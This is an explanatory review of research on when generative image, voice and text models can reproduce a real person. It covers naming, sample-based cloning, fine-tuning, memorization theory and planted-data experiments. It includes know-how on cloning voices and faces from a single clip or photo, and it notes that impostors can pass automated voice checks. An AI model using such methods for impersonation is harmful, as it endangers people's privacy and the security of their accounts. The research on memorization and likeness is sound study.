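# What determines which real individuals a generative model can convincingly reproduce

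## What it means for a model to reproduce a real person

A generative model is a program trained on a large collection of images, recordings or text to produce new items of the same kind. Its output can reproduce a particular real person's appearance, voice or writing style. The reproduction is convincing for only some people, and even for the same person, success can depend on the method used.

Image models given the name "Jodie Foster" return pictures with Foster's face, but given "Jolie Fuster", a made-up name with nearly the same spelling, they return a believable face that belongs to nobody in particular. Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *NAMESAKES*, built 1,269 such pairs of real and altered names, and the results for the most obscure real people were much like those for the made-up names. A private citizen's name should therefore produce an invented face too. But current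 systems such as OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 also accept a picture along with the instruction, so they don't have to rely on the name. Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026), in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, gave such systems one clear photo of each subject and had them place the person in new scenes. The face can be entirely new to the model. *AnyPhoto* (2026) reports tests on a benchmark of little-known people who do not appear in the training data.

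### How the models work, and where a person fits in

Much of the research on likeness concerns diffusion models, which are at bottom noise removers. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, give the basic recipe. Training takes a clean image *x*, draws random noise *ε*, and mixes the two:

x′ = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε

Here a_t falls from 1 (no noise) to 0 (only noise) as the step number *t* rises. The network estimates the noise, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error of that estimate. The weights are the millions or billions of numbers that determine how the network behaves. To make a picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time. A text encoder turns the user's prompt into numbers that guide the process.

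A name is only text in the prompt, so a likeness produced from it must come from what the model learned in training. *MagicNaming* (2024) reports that, for celebrities, the scene description and the name can be changed independently, so the same face can appear in a new scene or a new face in the same scene. The paper also describes an encoder trained to map a photo of an ordinary person to a point in the embedding space of celebrity names, which then serves as that person's "name".

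Speech models work differently. *Optimality of FSQ Tokens for Continuous Diffusion for Categorical Data* (2026) describes one called CosyVoice2, in which a language model turns the text into speech tokens, which are short codes for slices of sound. A second network turns the tokens into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time, and a third turns the spectrogram into audio. The system receives information about the speaker at two points. The language model gets a transcript and tokens from a reference recording, so that the delivery follows the recording, and the spectrogram network gets a numerical summary of the speaker's voice. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes ZONOS3-Mini, which takes either a clip or a summary of 192 numbers. A system of this design reads a name in the text aloud and doesn't use it to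 choose the voice. ZONOS3-Mini learned how voices vary in general from 6.1 million hours of audio, and the clip or summary determines which voice it uses.

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word, or piece of a word, from everything before it. It can draw on a writer's published work if enough of it was in the training data. Gupta and Ishihara (2026) note in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* that famous writers leave much more public material to learn from than ordinary people do. When the training data contains too little of a person's writing, the user can paste samples into the prompt.

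### Three routes to a likeness

When a model reproduces a person from a name, the user supplies no other material and only the general model's weights are used, so the result depends on what the developer's training data contained.

In reproduction from a sample, the user supplies a photo or recording of the person, or text they wrote, and the model copies from it without any change to its weights. Some systems keep the sample in processed form. ZONOS3-Mini keeps it as 192 numbers. Phota Labs, where Ren and colleagues work, builds a stored profile once from a set of photos and then uses it with several companies' image models. Both still count as reproduction from a sample because someone had to supply the material.

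Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, here on one person's images, recordings or texts. *Diffu-LoRA* (2026) describes the usual method for images. Each of a few photos gets a caption such as "a [V] dog", where [V] stands for a rare string of characters, and after training, using the string in a prompt produces that particular dog. The shared model can stay frozen while a small add-on file holds everything specific to the subject. With so few photos, the model's sense of the word "dog" may also shift, so that other dogs begin to look like this one. The same procedure works on people. *Decoupled Guidance* (2026) says that fine-tuning gives high fidelity, but that an identity written into the weights makes the rest of the scene harder to control. Some products, such as the Turkish speech system *Alania-2* (2026), offer both an instant clone from a clip and a fine-tuned one.

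Whether a remedy works depends on the route used to reproduce the person. Removing someone's photos from the training data can make a model worse at reproducing them from their name, but it doesn't stop a stranger from using a photo saved from a social media page.

### Copying a picture, learning a face, inventing one

When Nasr and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", it returned almost exactly the portrait of the American evangelist that was in its training set. This is image memorization, in which a model outputs a near-copy of a particular training image. The team measured the difference between the two images pixel by pixel, on a scale where 0 means identical, and counted anything at or below 0.15 as a copy. The Lotz picture scored 0.031. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG shifts it by about 0.02.

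By contrast, the prompt "A Photograph of Barack Obama" produced a picture that was plainly of Obama, yet the four closest training images were all more than 0.3 away, so the picture did not count as memorized under the team's definition. Nasr and colleagues call that definition intentionally conservative and grant that new, recognizable pictures of a person can harm privacy too. The Obama picture is a case of identity memorization, in which the model has learned a real person's appearance and can reproduce it in new pictures. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025) studies much the same thing under the name "imitation".

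Neither kind of memorization implies the other. The near-copy of Lotz's portrait doesn't show that the model could draw her in profile at a dinner table. Image memorization also need not involve a person. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) reports an audit of Stable Diffusion 2 with prompts already known to trigger copying. Of 1,576 outputs, 1,184 closely matched a source image, and most of the source images were product photos from a flooring company.

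The response to "Jolie Fuster" is an example of identity fabrication, in which the model has not learned the name and invents a plausible face for it. The face fits whatever the name suggests about sex, ethnicity or age, so it is easy to mistake for knowledge of a real person. A user who has never seen the real person may take the face for a likeness, and a critic may take it for a leak. Alper and colleagues set out to distinguish fabricated faces from learned ones without a reference photo.

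### Four properties of a person's material

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a model learns one person and not another, and people mix these reasons up when they say someone is "all over the internet."

Frequency is the number of training items that show or quote a given person. It is hard to count because a caption can name somebody who is not in the picture. Verma and colleagues found that only about 60% of the images whose captions named a person or artist they studied showed that person or that artist's work. Duplication is the number of times the same item, or a near-copy, appears in the training data. Distinctiveness is how much a person's face, voice or style differs from other people's, and consistency is how similar the items for one person are to each other.

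A hypothetical example shows how frequency, duplication, consistency and distinctiveness differ. Suppose a training set contains 500 copies of one portrait of Anna, because hundreds of websites reprinted the press release it came with, and 500 different photos of Beth. Both women have a frequency of 500, but duplication is 500 for Anna's portrait and 1 for each photo of Beth. Anna's images are perfectly consistent only because they are identical, while Beth's vary with her age, haircut and the lighting. The two women could be equally distinctive, since they could be lookalikes.

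Anna's name would plausibly bring back the portrait and little else, while Beth's would more plausibly produce new pictures of her. Counting images misses this difference, which is a real weakness in estimates of the imitation threshold, the number of training images at which a model begins to imitate people of a given kind recognizably. Verma and colleagues assume in their estimate that every image of a person contributes equally, which would give Anna and Beth the same standing. They list the diversity of the images among the factors they left for later work. Duplicates also affect consistency, because a person with many copies of the same image will look consistent unless researchers remove the copies first.

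### How researchers score a likeness

Pixel comparison can detect a copied portrait but can't identify the same face in a new picture. To do that, researchers use an embedding, a list of numbers that a recognition model assigns to a face, voice or text so that items from the same person lie close together. They compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which measures how closely the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. It equals the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths.

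Real face embeddings often have 512 numbers, but two are enough to show how similarity is calculated. Suppose one photo has the embedding (3, 4) and another has (4, 3). Each has length 5, so their similarity is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96. A third photo with the embedding (4, −3) has a similarity of (12 − 12) / 25 = 0 to the first. Doubling the first embedding to (6, 8) would change neither result, because similarity depends only on the embeddings' directions.

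Alper and colleagues generate four pictures from each name and average their similarity scores against a real photo of the person. For the actress Casey Wilson, two versions of Stable Diffusion XL scored above 0.37, while two versions of a rival model, Flux.1, scored below 0.07. The Stable Diffusion XL models had learned her face, whereas the Flux.1 models generated a made-up one. Any claim that AI can reproduce a particular person therefore needs to specify the model.

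The score that counts as a successful reproduction depends on how similarity is measured. In Verma and colleagues' graphs, people with very few training images score near 0, but little-known painters score about 0.2 because the tool for comparing art styles separates them less sharply. Ren and colleagues report an average of 0.64 for new pictures by GPT-Image-2, but they compare each output with an average over several photos of the subject, so this score can't be compared directly with Wilson's 0.37.

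Gupta and Ishihara show how to set a threshold for a convincing reproduction in one kind of text, Amazon product reviews. They measure cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. The average distance was 0.197 between reviews by the same person and 0.371 between reviews by different people, and a threshold of 0.265 best separated the two groups. The same distances give working measures of the properties above. Consistency is the average distance among six of a writer's reviews, and distinctiveness is the distance from the writer's average embedding to that of the nearest other writer.

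### Why a high score may convince nobody

A model can score well by copying the sample. *Meta-LoRA* (2025) points out that face scores rise when the output merely shares the reference photo's pose or gaze, so it compares each output with other photos of the person. For the same reason, *AnyPhoto* reports similarity to the reference photo separately from similarity to other photos. Copying can also raise scores for writing. In Gupta and Ishihara's test, 32.5% of the imitations by Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed the 0.265 threshold, while no other model exceeded 2.5%. Gemini had copied whole sentences from the samples, with about 700 exact matches under each of two prompts, compared with 58 between two sets of the writers' own reviews.

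The oddest result comes from speech. Clark and colleagues scored ZONOS3-Mini's clones at 81 out of 100 for similarity to the speaker, and other genuine recordings of the same speakers at 74. A clone cannot be more like a person than that person is. It can only be closer to one recording, or better suited to the scoring tool, and the developers had in fact used the same tool as part of the reward in the last stage of training. (The model already scored 80 before that stage, so the reward explains little of the gap.)

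Recognition models are also trained to decide whether two items come from the same person, not to judge how alike they seem. In *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained voice-recognition models under 35 conditions and compared their scores with listeners' ratings of how similar two speakers sounded. The models' recognition error rates had almost no relation to how well their scores agreed with the listeners (a correlation of +0.07). The study used only ratings for pairs of different speakers, so it does not directly test clones against originals, but it removes the usual reason for trusting the most accurate recognizer in place of human listeners. Agreement is better for faces but still uneven. Scores and human ratings correlated at 0.85 in Verma and colleagues' study and at 0.56 in Alper and colleagues',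 with 0.74 for White celebrities and 0.36 for Asian ones in the latter.

Whether a reproduction is convincing also depends on who judges it. *AlignFace* (2026) criticizes existing face metrics for assuming a single universal observer when groups of people judge resemblance differently. Ren and colleagues stress acquaintance. A stranger can compare a picture with a reference photo, but a sister or a colleague knows how the face moves and ages, and notices when something looks wrong. The raters in their preference study were all either the subjects or people who knew them personally, and they preferred Phota's system. This result calls for some caution because Phota sells the system and the raters considered picture quality and how well the images followed the prompt, as well as likeness. Such raters are still the right choice for studying impersonation, where the person to be fooled is often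 a relative or a co-worker. To pass a bank's automated voice check, however, an impostor may need only a high similarity score.

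## Why theory predicts that repeated and unusual examples are memorized

The example of Anna and Beth rested on the guess that a model would learn a portrait from 500 copies of it, but would learn a person's face from 500 different photos. The mathematics of training supports the first half of that guess fairly directly. It is less clear about unusual people, and theorists disagree about whether a model memorizes odd examples first or last.

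### How copies add up

Training lowers the average error over all *n* items in the collection. An item with *d* copies enters the average *d* times, so it accounts for a share *d/n* of the weight:

average error = Σ (dᵢ / n) · errorᵢ

The sum has one term for each distinct item. When the errors are equal, Anna's portrait has 500 times as much influence on the network as a picture that appears once.

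For diffusion models, theorists can write down the function that minimizes this average exactly. López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, describe it as a weighted average of the training pictures. Given a noisy picture *y*, the best guess at the clean one is

guess(y) = Σ wᵢ · xᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to dᵢ · exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

where xᵢ is a training picture, ‖y − xᵢ‖ is its distance from *y*, and σ is the noise level.

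Suppose each picture is a single pixel. The training set contains nine copies of a picture with brightness 0 and one picture with brightness 10, and the model has to guess the original brightness from a noisy value of 8. Under heavy noise (σ = 10), either brightness could have produced the 8, so the nine copies outweigh the bright picture and the guess is about 1.3. Under light noise (σ = 1), only the bright picture could plausibly have produced it, and the guess is almost exactly 10. Copies therefore matter most early in generation, when the noise is heavy. By the end, the nearest training picture has practically all the weight, and generation reproduces that picture.

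*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that reached this minimum would return only its training pictures, unless the training set grew exponentially with the number of dimensions in the data. Each picture would appear with probability *d/n*, so the model would memorize everybody, and copies would affect only how often each one appears. Real models produce new pictures, which means they stop short of the minimum, and any explanation of who gets memorized has to start with why they do.

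### What stops a real model

*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) sorts the explanations into three groups. The network may have too few weights for the size of the training set, training may avoid the exact minimum or stop before reaching it, or the network's design may favor recombining local patterns over storing whole pictures.

Bonnaire and colleagues argue that whether a model copies its training pictures depends on how long it trains. They trained small networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 grayscale faces, each 32 by 32 pixels. In their main series, the networks produced good new faces after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the set. Copying began after roughly 300 steps per face in the set, so doubling the number of faces doubled the delay. They attribute the delay to networks learning smooth functions first,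 since the exact minimizer is a jagged function with a separate dip around each training picture. Above a certain set size, which depends on the model, the network can't represent the jagged function, so more training doesn't lead to copying.

At 512 faces per step and 300 steps per face, the network had seen each face about 150,000 times before copying began. Models trained on billions of images see each image far fewer times. The exact figure doesn't transfer to them, because the networks in the experiment were tiny and Adam, the training algorithm most developers use, needs far fewer steps. But Marion and Wu found the same proportional delay on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos, with larger models starting to copy sooner. They consider it largely settled that the reason big diffusion models don't memorize most of their data is that developers stop training long before copying would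 begin.

This reassurance applies to a typical picture, but not to one with hundreds of copies. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) reports that when part of a collection is duplicated, a model memorizes the duplicates and still produces new pictures from the rest. The duplicates' larger share of the loss may explain why. A picture with 400 copies among 2.3 billion has the same share as a single picture among 5.75 million. With 100,000 copies, its share equals that of a single picture among 23,000, which is within the range where Bonnaire and colleagues saw copying. This is only an analogy, because the delay they found before copying also appeared when every training step used the whole set. Networks with small and large sets had then seen each face equally often, so they conclude that repetition alone doesn't explain the delay.

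A diffusion model retains traces of its training pictures even if training stops early. According to *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026), the gap between the model's error on those pictures and its error on unseen ones grows as training continues, whether or not any output is a copy.

### Counterfactual memorization

A model can also return something from its training data without having memorized it. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) gives the example of a language model that completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". That sentence may well be in the training data, but "John Doe" is such a common placeholder that the model would probably have produced it anyway. Similarly, a model may draw a man with ordinary features quite well even if it never trained on a picture of him.

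Counterfactual memorization deals with this by comparing models trained with and without the item:

mem(x) = average performance on x when x was in the training data − average performance on x when it was not

Each average is taken over many training runs on random subsets of the data. For diffusion models, *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the corresponding change in the expected error on the item. The definition is clear but takes a lot of computation to apply. To score 50 passages in a small language model, Tiwari and colleagues had to retrain it without each passage in turn, so they devised a less computationally demanding test that checks whether a passage is also likely after unrelated openings. In the largest LLaMA and OPT language models they tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that an older test counted as memorized were merely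 common.

A person's score depends heavily on what the researcher removes. Removing one of Anna's 500 identical portraits changes almost nothing, because 499 remain, so each copy scores near zero even if the model can reproduce the portrait perfectly. One of Beth's photos would also score low, because the model can learn her face from the others. To measure what the model learned about either woman, the researcher would have to remove all 500 of her items. An item-by-item score is therefore defined in a way that favors rare material, so evidence that "rare examples are memorized" in this sense doesn't conflict with evidence that models reproduce duplicates most often.

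### Feldman's long tail

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives the best-known theoretical reason to expect memorization of rare examples. It concerns classifiers, which assign labels to items. Feldman treats the data as a mixture of many small groups, such as photographs of one bird species from one angle. A few groups are common and many are rare, a pattern called a long tail. In a sample of *n* items, many groups will appear exactly once.

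Take one of these single examples. If its group makes up about 1/n of the world's data, memorizing the label will improve the classifier's answers on future members of the group. If the group is far rarer, memorizing the label gains nothing. But one example gives no way to tell these cases apart, so a classifier that aims for the best accuracy has to memorize both. Feldman puts the cost of refusing as

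expected error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples the classifier gets wrong)

where τ₁ is, in effect, the expected frequency of a group given that it appeared once. With 50,000 groups whose frequencies fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and a sample of 50,000, about 17% of the sample consists of single examples and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. A classifier that fits none of them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

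*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), a follow-up that set out to test the argument on real data, says that it can't be verified directly because it depends on an assumed distribution of group frequencies. The argument also concerns only what a model needs to reach the best possible accuracy, so a model whose accuracy is well below that may not have memorized anything rare.

### Does the argument carry over to generators?

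*Does Generation Require Memorization?* (Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2025) adapts Feldman's inequality to diffusion models and finds that the need to memorize depends on the noise level. Under light noise, small groups remain distinct and the model is still penalized for not fitting single examples. Heavy noise blurs the groups together, removing the long tail and most of the penalty. Memorization should therefore be necessary only for fine detail, not for the overall composition of a picture.

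Shah and colleagues tested this by training models at high noise levels only on pictures that they had already made noisy. With 300 training faces, the share of outputs they classed as exact copies fell from 48% to 30%, and image quality improved slightly. With 3,000 faces, copies were below half a percent with either training method. Much of the copying in small collections is therefore not needed for image quality, though these models had no text prompts. The researchers add that in text-to-image models the prompt itself is the main source of memorization, and their method alone barely reduced it.

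A name in the caption arguably makes the generator more like Feldman's classifier. Nobody can work out a stranger's face from their name, just as nobody can guess an arbitrary label, so a model must store something about Beth to do well on captions that name her. But the gain is tiny, because if Beth appears in 400 of 2.3 billion pictures, those pictures make up less than two ten-millionths of the training average. Feldman's argument therefore gives little reason to expect a real model to learn her, although it shows that a perfect model would.

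There is also a separate, geometric reason to expect unusual pictures to persist. López Amado and colleagues feed a picture to a denoiser, feed the result back in, and repeat. They then look for the highest noise setting at which the picture survives. For an exact denoiser and a picture with a small share θ of the data, whose only neighbor holds the rest, this limit is approximately

distance to the neighbor / √(2 · ln(1/θ))

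Doubling the distance doubles the limit, but the limit depends on the number of copies only through a logarithm. In a collection of 2.3 billion, going from 1 copy to 400 raises the limit by about 18%. On this measure, being unlike everyone else matters far more than being repeated. However, a model can retain a picture that ordinary sampling doesn't produce. When López Amado and colleagues planted unusual pictures in a small training set, their test detected some that appeared only once, while ordinary sampling produced none with fewer than about eight copies.

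Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, reach the opposite conclusion, that typical examples are memorized before unusual ones. They consider two hypotheses. Outliers might be memorized first because they account for most of the remaining error once a model handles typical cases well. Alternatively, examples built from common parts might come first because the model trains on those parts more often. To test this, they trained models on 20,000 artificial strings generated by a grammar in which some rules were more probable than others. No string appeared twice, so duplicates couldn't affect the result. The models reproduced strings made with common rules earlier in training than strings made with rare ones. The same pattern held for 10,000 celebrity photos, with rarity measured by how unusual each photo's combination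 of labels (such as "bald" or "wearing lipstick") was.

Part of the conflict between the two papers arises because they measure different things. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues record when the model first reproduces an example, while López Amado and colleagues measure how firmly the model has memorized it. An odd picture could be firmly memorized and still almost never appear in random sampling. Neither experiment used names or measured how distinctive a person's face was, as opposed to a picture, so neither shows whether people with striking faces are easier or harder to reproduce.

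### A lower bound for one person

Kothandaraman and Pytlarz (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, offer a guarantee about identity itself. Let α be the share of the training distribution that shows a given person, as judged by a perfect recognizer. Let δ be an upper limit on the total variation distance between the model's distribution and the data's. This distance is the largest difference, over every possible set of pictures, between the probability that a picture from the model falls in the set and the probability that one from the data does. All pictures of the person form one such set, so the two probabilities can differ there by at most δ:

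probability that the person appears ≥ α − δ

The chance of at least one appearance in N independent pictures is at least 1 − (1 − α + δ)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows whenever α exceeds δ. The paper applies this bound to Tom Cruise and concludes that preventing exact copies doesn't prevent a model from reproducing an identity.

For 400 images in 2.3 billion, α is about 0.00000017, or one in 5.75 million. A model that matched the data perfectly (δ = 0) would show the person about once in every 5.75 million unprompted pictures. An even chance of at least one appearance would take about 4 million pictures, and a 95% chance would take about 17 million. If δ were 0.0000001, the guaranteed rate would fall to about one in 13.5 million. If δ were equal to or greater than α, the model would not be guaranteed to show the person at all.

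Real models are almost certainly past that point. If one output in a million is a kind of picture that never occurs in the data, such as a hand with seven fingers, δ is at least 0.000001, nearly six times α. If "the data" means the actual training files, δ is close to 1 for a model that makes new pictures, because those files have probability 1 under the data and close to 0 under the model. The bound is then informative only about models that copy. It makes more sense if "the data" means the wider population the files came from, but then nobody can measure δ.

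### What changes when the prompt contains a name

The bound applies to pictures drawn at random, but an impersonator prompts the model with a name. The relevant share is then the person's share of the pictures whose captions contain that name. If that share is 60%, as in Verma and colleagues' study, 400 pictures of the person correspond to about 670 captions containing the name, and the starting probability rises from one in 5.75 million to 0.6. The bound becomes 0.6 − δ′, where δ′ is the distance between the model and the data for that name alone.

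δ′ can be large even when the overall δ is small. Those 670 captions are about 0.00000029 of the collection, so a model could get the name completely wrong and add no more than that to its overall distance. This is roughly what happens in identity fabrication. It takes an experiment to find out whether δ′ is small for a particular name.

Theory does explain why a name has so much influence once the model has learned it. In the exact denoiser, a caption works like a change in the number of copies, as López Amado and colleagues show, because it shifts weight toward the pictures that go with it. Here the shift is equivalent to multiplying the person's share by about three and a half million. Image generators then exaggerate the effect. At each step they make one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and combine them:

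guided prediction = prediction without prompt + g × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

where g is a setting greater than 1. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, prove under idealized assumptions that if the training error for a caption and its picture is low enough, the prediction with the prompt can match the picture at the very first step. The prediction without it starts near the average of all training pictures. Guidance then pushes the output away from that average. This may be how an unusual picture that random sampling would never find comes out when someone types its caption.

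### Predictions to test

- Planted pictures should come back more often as their number of copies rises. Removing duplicates should reduce copying sharply in a briefly trained model, and much less in one that makes very many passes over the data.
- Adding pictures of other people while keeping Beth's 500 should make her harder to reproduce if her share of the collection is what counts. If her pictures count mainly in relation to her own name, the additions should matter little. An imitation threshold stated as a fixed number of images assumes something close to the second.
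- With the number of copies held equal, unusual pictures should persist more strongly in the model but should not appear earlier in random samples. If they do appear earlier, the result of Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues doesn't generalize.
- Taking the name out of the prompt should reduce a little-photographed person's appearances by orders of magnitude, even if the rest of the description stays the same.
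- Retraining without one of Beth's photos should barely change her likeness, while retraining without any of them should leave the model inventing a face for her name.

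## Experiments that plant known examples in the training data

Researchers can test some of these predictions by planting chosen items in a training set and checking which ones the finished model reproduces. This design can show causes because the researcher decides, often at random, how many times each item appears. In ordinary web data, the number of copies is correlated with other properties of the item. A photo that hundreds of sites reprint probably shows someone famous, and it may also be a plain studio portrait with a standard caption. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about text, where a model may have memorized a sentence because it was common or because it is simple. If researchers randomly choose which sentences appear once and which appear 256 times, simplicity can't explain a difference in memorization between the two groups.

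Items that get no copies are just as useful. Wei and colleagues planted biographies of invented people and found that even models trained without those biographies could sometimes give a person's nationality from the name. This is similar to an image model guessing a plausible face for "Jolie Fuster". Telling such guesses apart from memory requires a comparison with unplanted people. The comparison is similar to counterfactual memorization, except that one training run can cover thousands of items.

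### Copies of a picture

In *SolidMark*, Kriplani, Pham and colleagues (2025) put a gray border around every training picture, choosing each border's shade at random. To test whether the model had memorized a picture, they gave it the picture and its caption and had it fill in the border. They counted the picture as memorized if the model's shade was close enough to the true one. The shade is unrelated to the picture, so only a model that has memorized the picture can get it right consistently. They trained a new Stable Diffusion 2.1 network on 200,000 web images and repeated 1,120 of these between 10 and 2,000 times.

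| Copies of each picture | Pictures in group | Within 0.1 | Within 0.05 | Within 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 176 (17.6%) | 91 (9.1%) | 9 (0.9%) |
| 100 | 100 | 30 (30%) | 10 (10%) | 2 (2%) |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2 (20%) | 2 (20%) | 1 (10%) |
| 2,000 | 10 | 4 (40%) | 2 (20%) | 0 |
| Random guessing | | 19–20% | about 10% | about 1% |

The figures for random guessing follow from the method and are not in the paper. If the model's shade and the true shade are both random, they are within δ of each other with probability 2δ − δ², which is 19% for δ = 0.1. A model that always painted medium gray would be that close 20% of the time.

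By that standard, there is no sign that the model memorized the pictures with 10 copies. The group with 100 copies beats chance at the loosest tolerance, where chance would produce 30 or more matches only about once in a hundred tries, but it does not clearly do so at the tighter ones. The groups of ten are too small to be conclusive, because chance alone would produce four or more matches about one time in eight. The results are consistent with memorization increasing with duplication, but they do not establish that it does.

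These results also don't show that the model failed to memorize the pictures with 1,000 copies. Kriplani and colleagues warn that their test can miss weak memorization and may work poorly when images are heavily duplicated. A model could presumably reproduce a portrait perfectly and still get its border wrong.

The team also fine-tuned the released Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 5,000 images, some of them in two to five copies. At the tightest tolerance, 10% of the images with two copies counted as memorized, compared with 36% of those with five. But each copy had its own shade, the model got ten tries per image, and a match with any of the shades counted. Ten random guesses would match one of two shades about 18% of the time and one of five shades about 40% of the time, so the extra shades alone could explain the increase.

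### The caption as a key

Two years earlier, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, had varied the captions as well as the number of copies. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on small collections, including one of 10,000 captioned web images, and generated 4,000 pictures from each model. They then used embeddings from a copy-detection model to find the training image most similar to each output. They scored each model by the 95th percentile of these similarities, so the score describes the outputs most likely to be copies.

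The model trained on web images scored 0.638 without duplicates. When some images came up five times as often, the score was 0.663 if each image kept the same caption and 0.576 if the captions varied, which was lower than without duplicates. As repetition increased further, the score rose until the chosen images were ten times as likely to come up, and then fell.

The length of training may explain why repetition added so little. Training ran for 100,000 steps with 16 images per step, which is about 160 passes over 10,000 images, so the model saw even the "unrepeated" ones many times. This fits the prediction that duplicates matter less when a model makes many passes over its data.

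Captions had a larger effect. On a collection of photos from ten object classes, copying was lowest when every image had the caption "An image" and highest when each had its own machine-written description. Unique strings of random words produced less copying than the descriptions. Somepalli and colleagues conclude that a specific caption helps the model retrieve one particular picture, especially when the caption fits what the picture shows. Visually simple images were also more prone to copying, with a correlation of about −0.3 between an image's complexity and its similarity score. If that holds for portraits, a headshot against a blank wall is more likely to be copied than a snapshot in a crowd.

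A person's name could work as either kind of caption, as a key in Anna's case and as something closer to a class label in Beth's. Somepalli and colleagues didn't test names, so this is an extrapolation from their captions.

Later work supports the finding about captions but complicates the proposed remedies. *Mitigate Replication and Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that more general captions alone cut a replication score from 0.662 to 0.449 with almost no change in image quality. Kriplani and colleagues, whose team includes Somepalli, retested four fixes that alter the prompt during generation, for example by adding random words or numbers. These had lowered the similarity score by 4% to 16%, but they changed the number of border matches by less than 3% at the loosest tolerance. They infer that pixel-level memorization depends more on the picture supplied than on the prompt. That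 may be right, but chance matches don't depend on the prompt either, so a count that contains many of them would also change little.

### Copies of a biography

The evidence from text is much stronger. Wei and colleagues trained language models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For each combination, they trained one model with planted texts and one without. They removed documents that already matched the planted texts, then randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Each model went through its data once, so if a text had 16 copies, the model was trained on it 16 times.

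Some of the planted texts were biographies of invented people, with facts such as birthplace, university, occupation and email address. Others were the opening lines of real cases before the European Court of Human Rights, which describe the person bringing the case.

One test checks whether the model predicts a planted biography better than one it never saw. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens scored 0.54 for biographies planted once, 0.65 for those planted four times, 0.90 for sixteen times and 1.00 for sixty-four. Because each biography's number of copies was chosen at random, the extra copies must have caused the increase.

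How much of a biography someone could get out of the model depended on the prompt. With 16 copies in the smaller corpus, the 8-billion-weight model supplied a missing fact almost every time, for both invented and real people, if the prompt contained the biography up to that point. With only an invented person's name, accuracy was far lower. The models could complete a long identification number when given the rest of the biography but could not produce it from the name. The weights contained information that the name alone didn't retrieve, so a test that supplies the surrounding text will overstate what a model can reproduce from a name.

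The *size of the corpus* also mattered. Wei and colleagues planted the same texts the same number of times in both corpora. On nearly every test, memorization of the planted people rose more slowly with the number of copies in the larger corpus, even though the extra text was about other things. This supports the idea that a person's share of the whole collection matters, and it is harder to reconcile with an imitation threshold stated as a fixed number of images.

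A person's share of the corpus can't be the whole explanation. Wei and colleagues also trained 1-billion-weight models in which all the planted texts fell within one quarter of training. The finished model had not memorized the texts if they fell in the first quarter, but if they fell in the last, it had memorized more than when the copies were spread throughout. The number of copies and the size of the corpus were the same, so the difference came from forgetting. Forgetting may also explain part of the corpus-size result, because a text with 16 copies comes up about every 3,000 training steps in the smaller corpus and every 15,000 in the larger.

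Fame, at least as measured by a book's popularity, made little difference when the number of copies was fixed. The team planted passages from books with more than 5,000 downloads and from books with fewer than 100, expecting the popular ones to benefit from other text that discusses them. There was no noticeable difference in the 1-billion-weight models and a slight one in the larger models.

### Repeated examples and varied examples

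The planted biographies separate two effects of adding data about a person. Exact repetition makes a model better at continuing a particular text, while varied examples make it better at using the text's information in a new setting.

Wei and colleagues tested this by replacing the identical copies of each biography with the same number of rewordings. When the prompt contained every other fact and the 8-billion-weight model had to choose the missing one, accuracy fell from 100% to 89%. When the prompt contained only the name, the model did better after training on rewordings than on exact copies, at least for people with many copies. The 1-billion-weight model trained on rewordings couldn't write out the facts from a name at all, so the benefit also depends on the model.

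Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, had already found a much larger effect in a more artificial setting. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography covering facts such as birth date, university and employer. After training a small language model on the biographies, they fine-tuned it to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half. Architecture and training settings stayed the same while the biographies changed:

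| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One fixed text | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, facts in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences in random order | 96.6% |

More exposure to the fixed text didn't help. A model with 682 million weights was trained on each biography 1,350 times and could reproduce the texts almost perfectly, but it still gave wrong answers to nearly every question about the people in the test half.

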